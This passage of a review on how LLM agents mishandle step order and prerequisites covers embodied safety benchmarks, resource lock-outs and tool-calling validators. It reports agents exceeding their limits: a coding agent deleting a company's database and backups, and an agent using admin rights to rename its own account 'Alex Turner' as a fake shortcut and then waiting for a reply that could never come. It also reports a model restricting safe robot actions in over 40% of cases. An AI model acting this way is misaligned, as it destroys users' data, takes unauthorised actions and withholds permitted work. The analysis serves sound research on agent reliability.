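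*SafeMind* (2025) comes closer to testing order alone. It includes 498 tasks in which the instruction lists three or four subtasks, either in no clear order or in a dangerous one. The agent has to do all of them and work out the safe order itself. In one task, the agent should fill the pot with water before turning on the stove, to avoid heating an empty pot. GPT-4o completed 99.8% of these tasks but did only 61.1% of them safely. Across the seven models tested, the share done safely ranged from 31% to 64%.

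Omitted subtasks should explain little of that gap, because the instruction already names the subtasks. Obedience may explain some of it, since an agent given instructions in a dangerous order might follow them as written even if it would have chosen a better order on its own. The scores also depend on GPT-4, which judged each plan against a written description of the safe order.

### Would these errors matter in a real kitchen?

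A dirty board and a stove left on are real hazards, but the case for washing eggs is much weaker. Eggs in SIMMER start out dirty, and Lu and colleagues give cracking an unwashed egg as an example of a missed prerequisite. But the USDA Agricultural Research Service advises people not to wash shop-bought eggs at home, because the water can carry contamination through pores in the shell. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland gives egg producers similar advice in *Egg Washing*. A model that skips washing the eggs therefore breaks SIMMER's rules but follows official advice. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the failures involved eggs.

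SIMMER also assumes that food always becomes contaminated when it touches a contaminated surface. In the test kitchen study, most of the salads stayed clean, presumably in part because some of the cooks washed their hands or the surfaces in between. A contaminated salad in SIMMER is therefore better understood as an unacceptable risk than as a prediction that someone would get ill, but that risk is still a good reason to reject the plan.

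### Checking at the moment of risk

Checking the final state works in the chicken example because, under SIMMER's rules, the lettuce's state records what it has touched. Many dangerous orders leave no such record. If an agent heats an empty pot and then fills it, the final state can look the same as if it had filled the pot first.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests safety during the plan by attaching each safety condition to a particular risky action. Some conditions must be met before the action, such as wiping a stained plate before putting an apple on it, and others after it, such as turning off a stove after using it. An agent that puts the apple down and then wipes the plate fails, although the plate is clean at the end.

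The test has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and the reference plans have 2 to 15 steps. The agent sees images of the room and chooses one action at a time. In the results below, the prompt contained only a general reminder to consider safety.

| Model | Task completed | Completed safely | Conditions met before a risky step | Conditions met after a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
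| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |

The agents usually remembered to turn the stove off but rarely dealt with a hazard before the risky step. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent can work out what to do after a risky step from its own list of past actions, whereas a hazard such as a stain on a plate is visible only in the images. When the prompt stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them overall. Most of its failures therefore seem to come from not recognising the condition rather than from being unable to fit it into a plan. As in SIMMER, though, the scores combine steps the agent took too late with steps it never took.

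In both tests, hazards during the work caused more trouble than hazards left at the end. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on average, using text descriptions of 243 household tasks with about 12 hazards each. Even after the models had reviewed their own plans, 67% of the tasks that ended unsafely had a hazard during the work, 19% had one left at the end, and 14% had both. Gemini 3 Pro, the safest model in the study, was the exception, as its unsafe tasks mostly involved something left on or open at the end. Forgotten final steps may make up a larger share of the errors as models get better at avoiding the others.

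### Newer models

The IS-Bench results are for models from 2024 and 2025. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, used a similar method to test models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 72 scenarios most relevant to ordering, one object rests on another and may fall if the agent moves the lower one first. GPT-5.4 completed 79% of these tasks, but only 49% safely. In comparable tasks without this arrangement, it completed 94%, and 93% safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70% of the tasks with stacked objects, and 44% safely, against 99% and 94% in the comparable tasks. The researchers attribute the unsafe results mainly to moving things in the wrong order. Completion rates were also lower with stacked objects, so these scenes were harder in other ways too.

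Models that plan well can still produce unsafe plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on 12,279 tasks without describing the dangers. Among the models that completed more than 90% of the tasks, 48% to 81% of the completed plans were safe. Larger open models were much better at planning than smaller ones but hardly better at recognizing danger.

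The newest models do better when someone asks them directly about a hazard. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, showed models images of a robot at work and asked how the robot should respond. Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot to carry on in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for a safeguard, a question, a refusal or human help, but it also restricted the robot in over 40% of the cases where it was safe to proceed.

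The model made each of these decisions separately, about a scene it had just seen. A model that does this well may still write an unsafe plan. In the study by Farag and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B correctly judged 92.6% of single actions as safe or unsafe, but only about half of its plans avoided every hazard, even with the prompt that worked best for it.

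## Using up or destroying what a later step needs

In the database example, the agent could still undo the lock-out caused by the full disk. Other steps make the goal permanently unreachable, because they make false a fact that every remaining route to the goal needs, and no available action can make it true again.

An agent can cause a lock-out by using up a limited resource, deleting something it still needs, blocking a channel its later commands must use, or cutting off its own access. The step usually does what the agent intended, such as freeing space or stopping a slow program, and the harm comes from a side effect.

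### Spending a limited quantity

An agent that checks only whether it has enough money for each payment can spend money that a later step needs. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample itinerary for three people spending two days in Nanjing. It costs 2,923 yuan, including 882 yuan for a birthday dinner. Suppose the group has 3,000 yuan and an agent pays for things as the trip goes along. The agent can afford the dinner when it books it, but the whole itinerary leaves only 77 yuan, so the group cannot add another sight that costs 30 yuan each, or 90 yuan in total. If that was the sight they most wanted to see, the agent needed to choose a cheaper dinner the day before.

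The test has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent looks up trains, hotels, opening hours and distances, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule with costs. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did best among the 2025 models tested. It averaged 88.5 out of 100 for feasibility and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of cases, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were correct in every respect. A single budget overrun or schedule conflict makes an itinerary fail.

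In the shopping tasks, coupons can make a more expensive item the right choice. For example, if a coupon takes 100 yuan off any order above a certain total, spending 20 yuan more to exceed that total saves 80 yuan overall. An agent that minimises each price separately will miss this saving.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common error was failing to make the parts of a plan fit together, which they counted 101 times in 80 travel runs and 52 times in 60 shopping runs. This category includes overspending, but also overlapping appointments and too many similar restaurants. The agents only wrote itineraries or filled shopping carts and could revise them before submitting, so no mistake made before then could permanently block a later step. The results therefore measure how well an agent accounts for a shared budget when it can still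 undo its mistakes.

Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues (2025), in *HeroBench*, tested a stricter kind of accounting. Their tasks take place in a role-playing game in which the agent has to make equipment, often in order to defeat a monster. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and those may need ingredients of their own. If one unit of item i takes nᵢⱼ units of ingredient j, the total number of j that the agent needs is

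Nⱼ = gⱼ + Σᵢ nᵢⱼNᵢ

where gⱼ is the number of j that the goal itself requires. As an invented example, suppose a sword takes five metal bars, a shield takes three, and each bar takes four pieces of ore. An agent that needs both has to collect 32 pieces of ore. If it counts only the sword, it collects 20 and makes five bars. It can then make the shield without any error message, but that leaves two bars, and it can no longer make the sword.

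The agent has to write its entire plan as a program before the first action, so it cannot go back for more ore if it runs short, as it could in ordinary play. The hardest standard tasks need about 660 actions on average. The table shows results for five reasoning models on 180 tasks. Its last column gives the share of all tasks in which the model failed and made at least one mistake in carrying out its plan, such as collecting the wrong amount of a resource or going to the wrong place.

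| Model | All tasks solved | Hardest standard tasks solved | Failed with an execution mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 80% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 55% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 25% | 8.9% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 5% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 10% | 25.6% |

Anokhin and colleagues do not report wrong amounts separately, so the last column is an upper limit on failures due to miscounting, and that limit is low for the two best models. All five models failed more often by choosing the wrong equipment. Choosing the right equipment requires comparing many combinations of attack and defence values. By 2025, then, the strongest models could usually keep exact counts over hundreds of actions when they had complete recipes and nothing unexpected happened.

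Unlike ore, time can't be replaced once an agent has used it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents machine learning research tasks with a limit of 12 hours and $10 for the main runs. Some agents started long experiments before checking that their code worked, or left no time to have the results graded. Starting an experiment early keeps the computer from sitting idle, but a faulty experiment uses up hours that the agent needs for a correct one.

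The researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Lack of time was therefore not the main reason for the poor results. The limited space in the model's prompt may have constrained the agents more. Long tool outputs often filled it with irrelevant text, and the agents worked less reliably as it filled up. Printing an entire log, for example, can push out a fact that the agent needs later.

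### Deleting something still needed

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups. With an independent backup, a company can restore a database deleted by mistake and lose only the changes made since the backup. Deleting the backups too removes the usual means of recovery.

Backups can depend on the original database in several ways. They may be on the same disk, the hosting service may treat them as part of the database's storage and delete them with it, or the same password may allow someone to delete both. Such backups can still protect against other problems, such as a faulty update that corrupts some records.

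The planning notation from the database example helps explain why this kind of deletion can look safe. Suppose the rule for "delete storage" requires a backup, and the only backup is inside that storage. The precondition holds when the agent checks it, but the action's delete list includes both "database intact" and "backup exists". A validator that checks only whether preconditions hold before the action will accept the step. The rule has to require a backup that will still exist afterwards, which in the example means a copy on another machine.

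Agents also destroy unfinished work. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, had agents using Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 build software that tracks fruit flies in video and analyses how they walk. Some stages train a model for an hour or more. In four cases, an agent stopped a training program because it believed the program had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

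In the most extreme case, the agent stopped a training run that it had started 11 minutes earlier. The list of running programs showed a time of 458 minutes, which was the combined working time of the about 43 processor cores the program was using. The agent took this for elapsed time, concluded that something was very slow, and started a new run. Stopping a program that appeared to have been stuck for more than seven hours was reasonable, and the mistake lost only a few minutes' progress. Near the end of a long job, the same misreading could destroy most of a day's progress.

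Another agent in the study deleted the folder for its model of the flies' body parts and began training a replacement in a single command. Horstmann and colleagues cite this run as a good example of parallel work, because the agent improved other code while the training ran. But if the folder held a usable model, the agent had nothing to submit until the training finished. It could have trained the new model in a separate folder and deleted the old one only after testing the replacement, the same order as in the five-step database plan.

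Keeping old versions helps only if the agent can tell which one is best. When agents had to track the flies' bodies without a score to guide them, they submitted a version worse than an earlier one in six of the eight runs that produced several versions. When they had to locate body parts and could measure their error, they submitted their best version in nine of eleven runs.

### Blocking a shared channel

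Nearly everything an agent does through a terminal requires the terminal to accept its commands, but descriptions of individual commands rarely include this precondition. A program that never finishes or is still waiting for input can stop the terminal from accepting commands.

An agent can write a file from a terminal by entering a command, the text of the file, and then an agreed marker that ends the text. Until the marker arrives, the terminal treats everything it receives as part of the file. If the marker is missing or the terminal does not recognise it, the agent's next commands also become text in the file, including any meant to find out what went wrong.

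Horstmann and colleagues found unresponsive terminals in 5 of 42 runs with Terminus-2, an agent program that works through a terminal session. In one run, the agent wrote a script to analyse the flies' leg movements while an earlier script was still running, and the terminal kept showing the same line of code. The agent waited, then tried to interrupt the program several times, entered the end marker, and sent the end-of-input signal, but the terminal did not recover for 82 minutes. The agent later attributed the blockage to unfinished input from the new script, though the slow earlier script may also have contributed.

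Sending the second script and then waiting both seemed reasonable because the agent expected the first script to finish shortly. The agent did get its terminal back, but runs with this agent and model on this task took only about an hour and a half on average. The agent had to attempt every repair through the blocked terminal. A second terminal would have let it look at the running programs and stop the one responsible.

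### Cutting off one's own access or process

Agents often run a long program in the background while they do something else. If the program is too slow or has a bug, they need to stop it. Agents commonly either stop the program by its process number, which identifies one running program, or stop every program whose description contains a certain word.

Horstmann and colleagues found that in 2 of 27 Claude Code runs, the agent ended its own session by stopping every program that matched a search term. One of these agents had started a script called fly_pipeline.py in the background, then thought of a way to make it faster and decided to stop the old version and run a new one. Its command stopped every program with "fly_pipeline" in its description, including the agent's own session.

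The agent's own process was one of them. The researchers had started Claude Code with the full task instructions in the command line, and those instructions named the script, so the agent's process contained the word too. The search command excluded the search program from the results, which is a standard precaution, but not the agent.

The agent could have stopped the script more safely by using its process number, 6230, which the system returned when the script started. This agent (the one that misread 458 minutes) had correctly stopped a training program by its number earlier in the same run, but this time it used a search that matched too much.

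Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a similar case, also with Claude Code. The agent found duplicate Python programs and tried to stop them before starting again. Its first command picked out usernames instead of process numbers. Its second force-stopped every Python program on the machine, including the agent itself. Starting afresh was a sensible response to a confusing situation, and most of the programs the command stopped were probably intended targets. The researchers recommend isolating agents so that they can see and stop only the processes they started.

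These are a few cases among dozens of runs, so the error seems to be uncommon. But unlike most other errors, it leaves the agent unable to respond, because the agent loop has stopped. A person or another program has to restart it. Losing access to a remote server has much the same effect, except that the agent's process keeps running and every further command fails.

### Why a harmful step can look like the best one

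In most of these cases, the harmful action helped at first and caused problems later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language model agents are prone to this because they tend to choose each action by how good it looks now. They call this a greedy policy. In state s, it picks the action a with the highest score û(s, a), and that score need not reflect what happens later.

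A greedy policy, which always takes the action it scores highest, can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose it scores action a above action b. If a leads to a state where no further reward is possible and b leads to a reward of M, the policy takes a and gets zero, however large M is. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, can fail in the same way, because enough high-scoring bad options can crowd out the good one at the first step.

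To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a network that links things such as people and places by their relations. The agent starts from something the question mentions and follows links until it reaches the answer. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained a correct path. The researchers planted traps, first moves that scored well but led to poor regions of the graph. They studied the agents' errors mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

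The comparison covered four ways of choosing moves. The single-step method takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial paths. Lookahead tries a few short continuations of each move before choosing. FLARE, the paper's own method, explores continuations up to three steps deep by default and uses their results to revise the value of the first move. It then takes only that move and plans again.

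| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that took the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Runs that recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Looking ahead more than halved the share of runs that took the trap. Even with FLARE, agents recovered from fewer than a third of first errors, so most of the benefit probably came from avoiding mistakes rather than recovering from them. An intervention supports this. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap move.

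Following a link in a knowledge graph destroys nothing, so the correct path is still available after a wrong turn. Agents in this experiment failed to recover because of how they searched. The results on recovery therefore do not carry over directly to real lock-outs, such as deleting the only copy of a file, where better searching cannot help. The results on the first move are more relevant, because an immediate benefit can also mislead an agent that is choosing whether to delete a file.

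Lookahead is also easier in a graph, where the agent can try out a move without consequences and knows exactly where each link leads. On a server, it would have to predict the effects of a command from a description or from the model's knowledge. Lookahead will miss any problem that the agent's rules leave out, such as the chance of a failed conversion in the database example. If the agent looks only three steps ahead, it will not find out at step 5 that step 180 needs the file it is about to delete.

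The broader claim that step-by-step reasoning cannot amount to planning is harder to accept, because the proof applies only to scores that ignore the future, and a model can consider later consequences before it scores an action. Reasoning models have written valid plans of more than a thousand steps in classical planning tests, which a purely greedy policy would be unlikely to manage. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, FLARE completed 77.8% of the tasks and plain ReAct completed 61.3%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Agents clearly benefit from considering consequences, but they may not need a separate search procedure to do so.

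### Recognising a dead end

To avoid a lock-out, an agent must recognise a dead end before entering it. Anokhin and colleagues tested a limited form of this by adding decoy items to their hardest tasks. The decoys looked like useful equipment, but a necessary ingredient, resource or workshop was missing, so any plan that depended on making one was impossible to complete.

The decoys barely changed how many tasks the strongest models solved. In these tasks, which also required the character to gain skills, Grok 4 solved 65% with or without decoys. GPT-5 went from 15% without decoys to 20% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 10% to 5%. Each condition had about 20 tasks, so a five-point change is about one task. However, Grok 4's average progress fell from 92.9 to 78.8 out of 100 with decoys, so when it failed, it usually failed earlier.

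These models could inspect the complete recipes before acting, which makes an impossible item easier to spot. Spotting one is also a different skill from declaring a whole task impossible, which older models rarely did. It is harder for an agent that has already acted to work out from incomplete evidence whether it can still make progress.

In one run reported by Garikaparthi and colleagues, an agent started three training programs in parallel, saw that their logs were empty, concluded that the programs had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The programs may not have written anything yet. The agent scored zero on the task.

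In the other, a training program crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13, and each time found the same time stamp and size (10,682 bytes). It remarked that the time stamp was stuck, but because memory use had risen, it decided that the program was probably still working and had not yet written its output to the file. It kept waiting, although restarting the training would have made the goal achievable again.

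## Broken dependencies in web, office and tool-calling tasks

Tasks in offices and online services often depend on settings and permission, as well as on data such as a customer's number. An agent may have to switch on a phone's mobile connection before it can send a message, or get approval before it issues a refund. Software usually rejects a call that comes too early, but agents often fix the error and finish the task, so it is hard to say how much these errors matter.

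In an example from *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to remove a contact from an address book that stores each contact under an internal identifier. The agent passes the contact's phone number to the "remove" tool instead of the identifier. Both are strings, so the format is valid, but no contact has that identifier and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches by phone number, gets the identifier and removes the contact, using three calls for a task that needed two.

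### Settings the user doesn't mention

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on dependencies that the user's request leaves out. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for things like contacts, messages, reminders and phone settings. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a message while cellular service is off. The message tool returns a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it should turn the service on and try again. In a harder version, the phone is also in low battery mode, which prevents the agent from turning on cellular service. The agent has to switch off low battery mode before it can turn on the service and send the message.

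In the simpler scenario, the scoring lets the agent turn on the service and look up the contact in either order, but it must do both before it sends the message. These required events, called milestones, form a partial order like the ones in partial-order planning. A scenario can also have "minefields", events that must not happen. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that returns it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which set its score for that run to zero.

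Some larger models did worse than smaller ones on the hidden dependencies. GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100, compared with 82.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5, compared with 84.5 for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger models tended to issue several calls at once, even when one depended on another. For example, if an agent turns on cellular service and sends a message in the same batch, the message can fail because the service isn't on yet. Issuing calls together is often fine, since about a third of the tools that *ParaAgent* mapped have no recorded dependency on any other tool, but the agent has to recognize when one call depends on another.

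With nested dependencies, models often lost track of the original problem and repeated the same failed call. These models all date from 2023 and 2024, but hidden dependencies still cause invalid calls in newer ones. When Rezaeian and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 200 ToolSandbox scenarios with the ReAct method, 52 runs contained at least one such call.

### Measuring where a run first breaks

A final score does not distinguish an agent that looked up the identifier first from one that guessed, failed and repaired the mistake. To separate them, Rezaeian and colleagues replay each run with a validator. A call counts as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, the explicit preconditions hold and any values the call refers to already exist. For a run of T calls, they define these measures:

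| Measure | Definition | The contact-removal run |
|---|---|---|
| First-error depth | Position of the first call that could not be executed, or T + 1 if all could | 1 |
| Survival curve at depth k | Share of all runs that made at least k calls and could execute the first k | Counts as zero at every depth |
| Clean-run rate (the paper's "trajectory executability rate") | Share of runs in which every call could be executed | Not clean |
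| Recovery rate | Share of runs with an invalid call that still succeeded | Recovered |

The survival curve falls when runs end as well as when they break, because a run that finishes cleanly after three calls counts as zero at depth 4. On ToolSandbox, 74% of GPT-5.4's plain ReAct runs were clean, but only 47% of all its plain ReAct runs reached four clean calls, because many tasks need fewer than four.

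Final success has a simple relation to the other measures. If q is the clean-run rate, s is the success rate among clean runs and r is the recovery rate, then

P(success) = qs + (1 − q)r

The equation holds exactly because every run is either clean or not. In one set of 200 runs by Llama 4 Maverick, 10 were clean and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, a recovery rate of 72.6%. The overall success rate is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74. This rate alone does not show that 93% of the successful runs contained an invalid call.

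### Following a plan nobody checked

Those 200 runs came from an agent that had to write a plan before acting and then follow it. Rezaeian and colleagues compared this method with plain ReAct and with an agent that wrote a plan but could depart from it. One test was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether models can call software functions correctly over several requests. The results below are for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, with 200 tasks per test.

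| Test | Method | Clean runs | Recovery rate | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | No plan | 69% | 0% of 61 | 61% |
| BFCL | Plan, free to depart from it | 78% | 0% of 44 | 78% |
| BFCL | Plan, required to follow it | 47% | 88% of 106 | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | No plan | 74% | 27% of 52 | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan, free to depart from it | 82% | 17% of 35 | 61% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan, required to follow it | 48% | 73% of 103 | 69% |

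On BFCL, requiring the agent to follow an unchecked plan raised success from 61% to 94% and lowered the share of clean runs from 69% to 47%. Planning in itself does not seem to be the problem, because the agent that could depart from its plan had more clean runs than the agent without one. The invalid calls probably came from treating the plan as settled. (When a language model checked the plan before the agent followed it, 94% of runs were clean and 94% succeeded.)

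Without a plan, GPT-5.4 never succeeded on BFCL after an invalid call, but with a binding plan it nearly always did. One untested explanation is that the two methods go wrong in different ways. A plan written in advance can skip a lookup and fill in a guessed value, which is easy to correct once the tool rejects it. In support of this, 23% of the plan-following runs went wrong on the first call, compared with 5% of the runs without a plan. An agent that chooses each call as it goes may make fewer mistakes of this sort, so a larger share of its mistakes could come from misunderstanding the task.

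The effect also depends on the setting. Rezaeian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 164 airline and retail customer service tasks from a test called τ³-bench. Without a plan, 95% of GPT-5.4's runs were clean and 43% succeeded, compared with 93% and 51% with a binding plan. Each method was run only once per task, so neither difference is firmly established.

### When a rejected call matters

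In the contact example, the failed call changed nothing and wasted one step. Trying a call and reading the error can be a sensible way to find out what is wrong. ToolSandbox treats this as the normal way to discover that cellular service is off, although the validator marks any such run as broken from that call on. If calls use few resources and a rejected call has no effect, the final success rate is the more useful measure.

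A rejected call does more harm when the service reacts to failures, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. A call can also fail halfway. If a booking tool charges a card, finds that the seat is gone and returns an error, an agent that simply retries may pay twice. For tasks like this, an operator would want to know how early and how often errors occur in a run, even if most runs succeed in the end.

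Invalid calls are also a sign that the agent is guessing. Guessing the phone number did no harm because no contact had it as an identifier. Guessing a customer number is more dangerous, since these numbers often run in sequence and a wrong one may well belong to somebody else. If the agent guesses 1043 when the customer is 1034, it can update the wrong record, and the validator will count the call as executable.

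In the airline and shop tasks, 95% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid call, but fewer than half of those runs succeeded. Most of the failures therefore occurred in runs where the software accepted every call.

### Judging plans without running them

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (APB; Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the plans themselves, testing 12 models on 4,209 cases in 22 areas. In some cases, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls. In others, it receives a partly finished run, including the tool outputs, and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model judges the answers and sorts the errors into six types. One type, logic errors, covers missing prerequisites, illogical order, invalid causal dependencies and circular reasoning.

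| Model | Whole plan correct | Whole plans with a logic error | Next steps correct | Next steps with a logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 6.3% | 77.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.9% | 80.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 77.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 31.3% |

Newer models made far fewer logic errors than GPT-4o. When GPT-5 wrote whole plans, its most common fault was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, which happened in 16.4% of the plans. When it continued half-finished runs, its most common fault was logic errors. This is consistent with the tests in which agents lost track of the state while acting, but it doesn't prove that dependencies are harder to handle partway through a task, because the two sets of cases differ. The logic category also covers more than ordering, so its rates are upper limits on the rates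 of dependency and ordering errors.

APB also includes tasks that cannot be done. When the researchers removed a required tool, GPT-5 declined in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%. When they removed necessary information from the request, the models declined in 40% and 19% of cases, respectively. Both declined more often when the request contained an explicit contradiction (80% and 72%). A missing prerequisite is harder to notice than a contradiction because nothing in the text indicates it.

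Sun and colleagues had three models carry out 200 ToolSandbox tasks to test whether better plans lead to better results. Having the models write a plan first changed their scores by between −1.6 and +2.9 points, which supports unchecked plans less strongly than the BFCL results do. Revising the plan after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro added another 3.4 to 5.5 points. The critic had instructions not to leak the answer, so it may have had information that a critic in ordinary use would lack.

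### Finding the tools as well as the order

An agent in a large company may have access to far more tools than fit in its prompt. It then has to search for them, often without knowing which intermediate facts it will need. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others. The refund tool, for instance, needs an order number, which the agent may have to get from another tool that needs a different input. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

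If Dₜ is the set of facts the agent has after t steps, a successful call to tool τ gives

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ D_out(τ)

where D_out(τ) is what the tool returns. In the notation of classical planning, every delete list is empty. No call can undo an earlier one, so the agent cannot lock itself out except by running out of turns. The tasks still proved difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%.

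Invalid calls explain some of the weakest results. More than half of GPT-5.4 Mini's calls were invalid, and it solved 3.1% of the tasks. Only 6.3% of the full GPT-5.4's calls were invalid, so most of its failures need another explanation. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that in tasks with branching dependencies, failures often come more from building the wrong dependency graph than from picking one wrong tool.

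In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent obtained something useful, then made an unproductive call and made no further progress. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues examined, 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs came after the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. The agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, even when they needed one from an earlier search.

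Models that more often searched backwards, from a required fact to the tools that could supply it, also solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.80 across ten models). A partial-order planner does much the same when it closes an open condition. The correlation is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and a stronger model may do everything better.

GPT-5.4 also gave up too easily. In 77.3% of the failures in this analysis, it ended by stating that it could not find the answer, although the prompt specified that every task had a solution. The older models in the study with hidden rules gave up too rarely.

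Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the useful tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Tools that failed silently, such as a refund tool that returned "tuna" as the refund status, did the most damage. After a silent failure, GPT-5.4 passed the false value to a later tool 55.9% of the time. The error is then latent in the data, since each later call that uses the value can look valid. When a tool returned an explicit error, none of the agents used the error message as a value, though some kept searching for tools that would have come after the failed call.

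### Websites

On a website, an agent has the added difficulty of operating the page. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tried to separate this difficulty from planning, using 104 tasks on live sites. In one task, the agent has to find the GameStop shop nearest to a given postcode, with its opening hours, and set it as the home store. The high-level dependencies are simple, as the agent has to find the shop before it can select it.

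The researchers gave the agent a correct high-level plan, based on steps that human experts had marked as essential. Even with this plan, the agent failed most tasks, succeeding in 36.4% with GPT-5 nano, 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models' own plans were also fairly good. GPT-5 nano left out only 4.2% of the human steps when it planned in ordinary language, and 2.2% when it used PDDL, a standard planning language that lists preconditions and effects. Extra steps were a bigger problem in its plans. On the page, 34.2% of its actions changed nothing, and 32% of the addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. About a tenth of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times.

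Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. That seems right for these models, but "execution" here can include small dependencies that the high-level plan leaves out. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, a welcome message covered the page of a file-sharing site, and the agent had to close it before doing anything else. The plan "open the file" was correct but left out this step, which was two levels below it. One agent that read pages as text could not click the "x" and got stuck.

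One round of replanning after exploring the site improved results considerably, even though the new plans matched the human ones less closely. Some prerequisites on a website become visible only once the agent reaches the site. The evidence comes from three small, cheap models, and GPT-5 nano also judged whether each step had succeeded. Larger models may make a different mix of errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers over 3,100 runs in several domains, attributes more failures to planning errors and forgetting.

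### The account named Alex Turner

In another run from TheAgentCompany, an agent appeared to satisfy a prerequisite without actually doing so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the run from the published log. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex, and waited.

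The agent waited for the remaining 81 turns, reporting each time that it had no reply yet. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and had not changed the account name back. *TheAgentCompany* briefly describes what appears to be the same run, but says the agent renamed another user after failing to find the right person. The paper calls this a fake shortcut that skips the hard part of the task.

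To ask Alex anything, the agent needed an account that Alex would read, but renaming an account only ensured that one with Alex's name existed. A validator that checked only whether the message's recipient was called "Alex Turner" would have accepted the renamed account. To prevent this, the validator would have to identify the person by something the agent cannot edit, such as a staff number from a separate directory.

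The chat software allowed the change because the agent had administrator rights. Nothing in the task authorised the agent to edit user records, so this was also an update without permission, but no error message flagged it. The obvious alternative was to search the staff directory.

Waiting was reasonable only if Alex had received the question. The agent never checked this, although two pages it saw contained evidence that something was wrong. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Restarting it from an earlier point would have cleared its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the chat system would still have an administrator account under Alex Turner's name.

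## How early errors grow in long software and database tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose each step is right with probability p, errors are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 10-step task 90.4% of the time but a 100-step task only 36.6% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need about a 99.9% chance of getting each step right.

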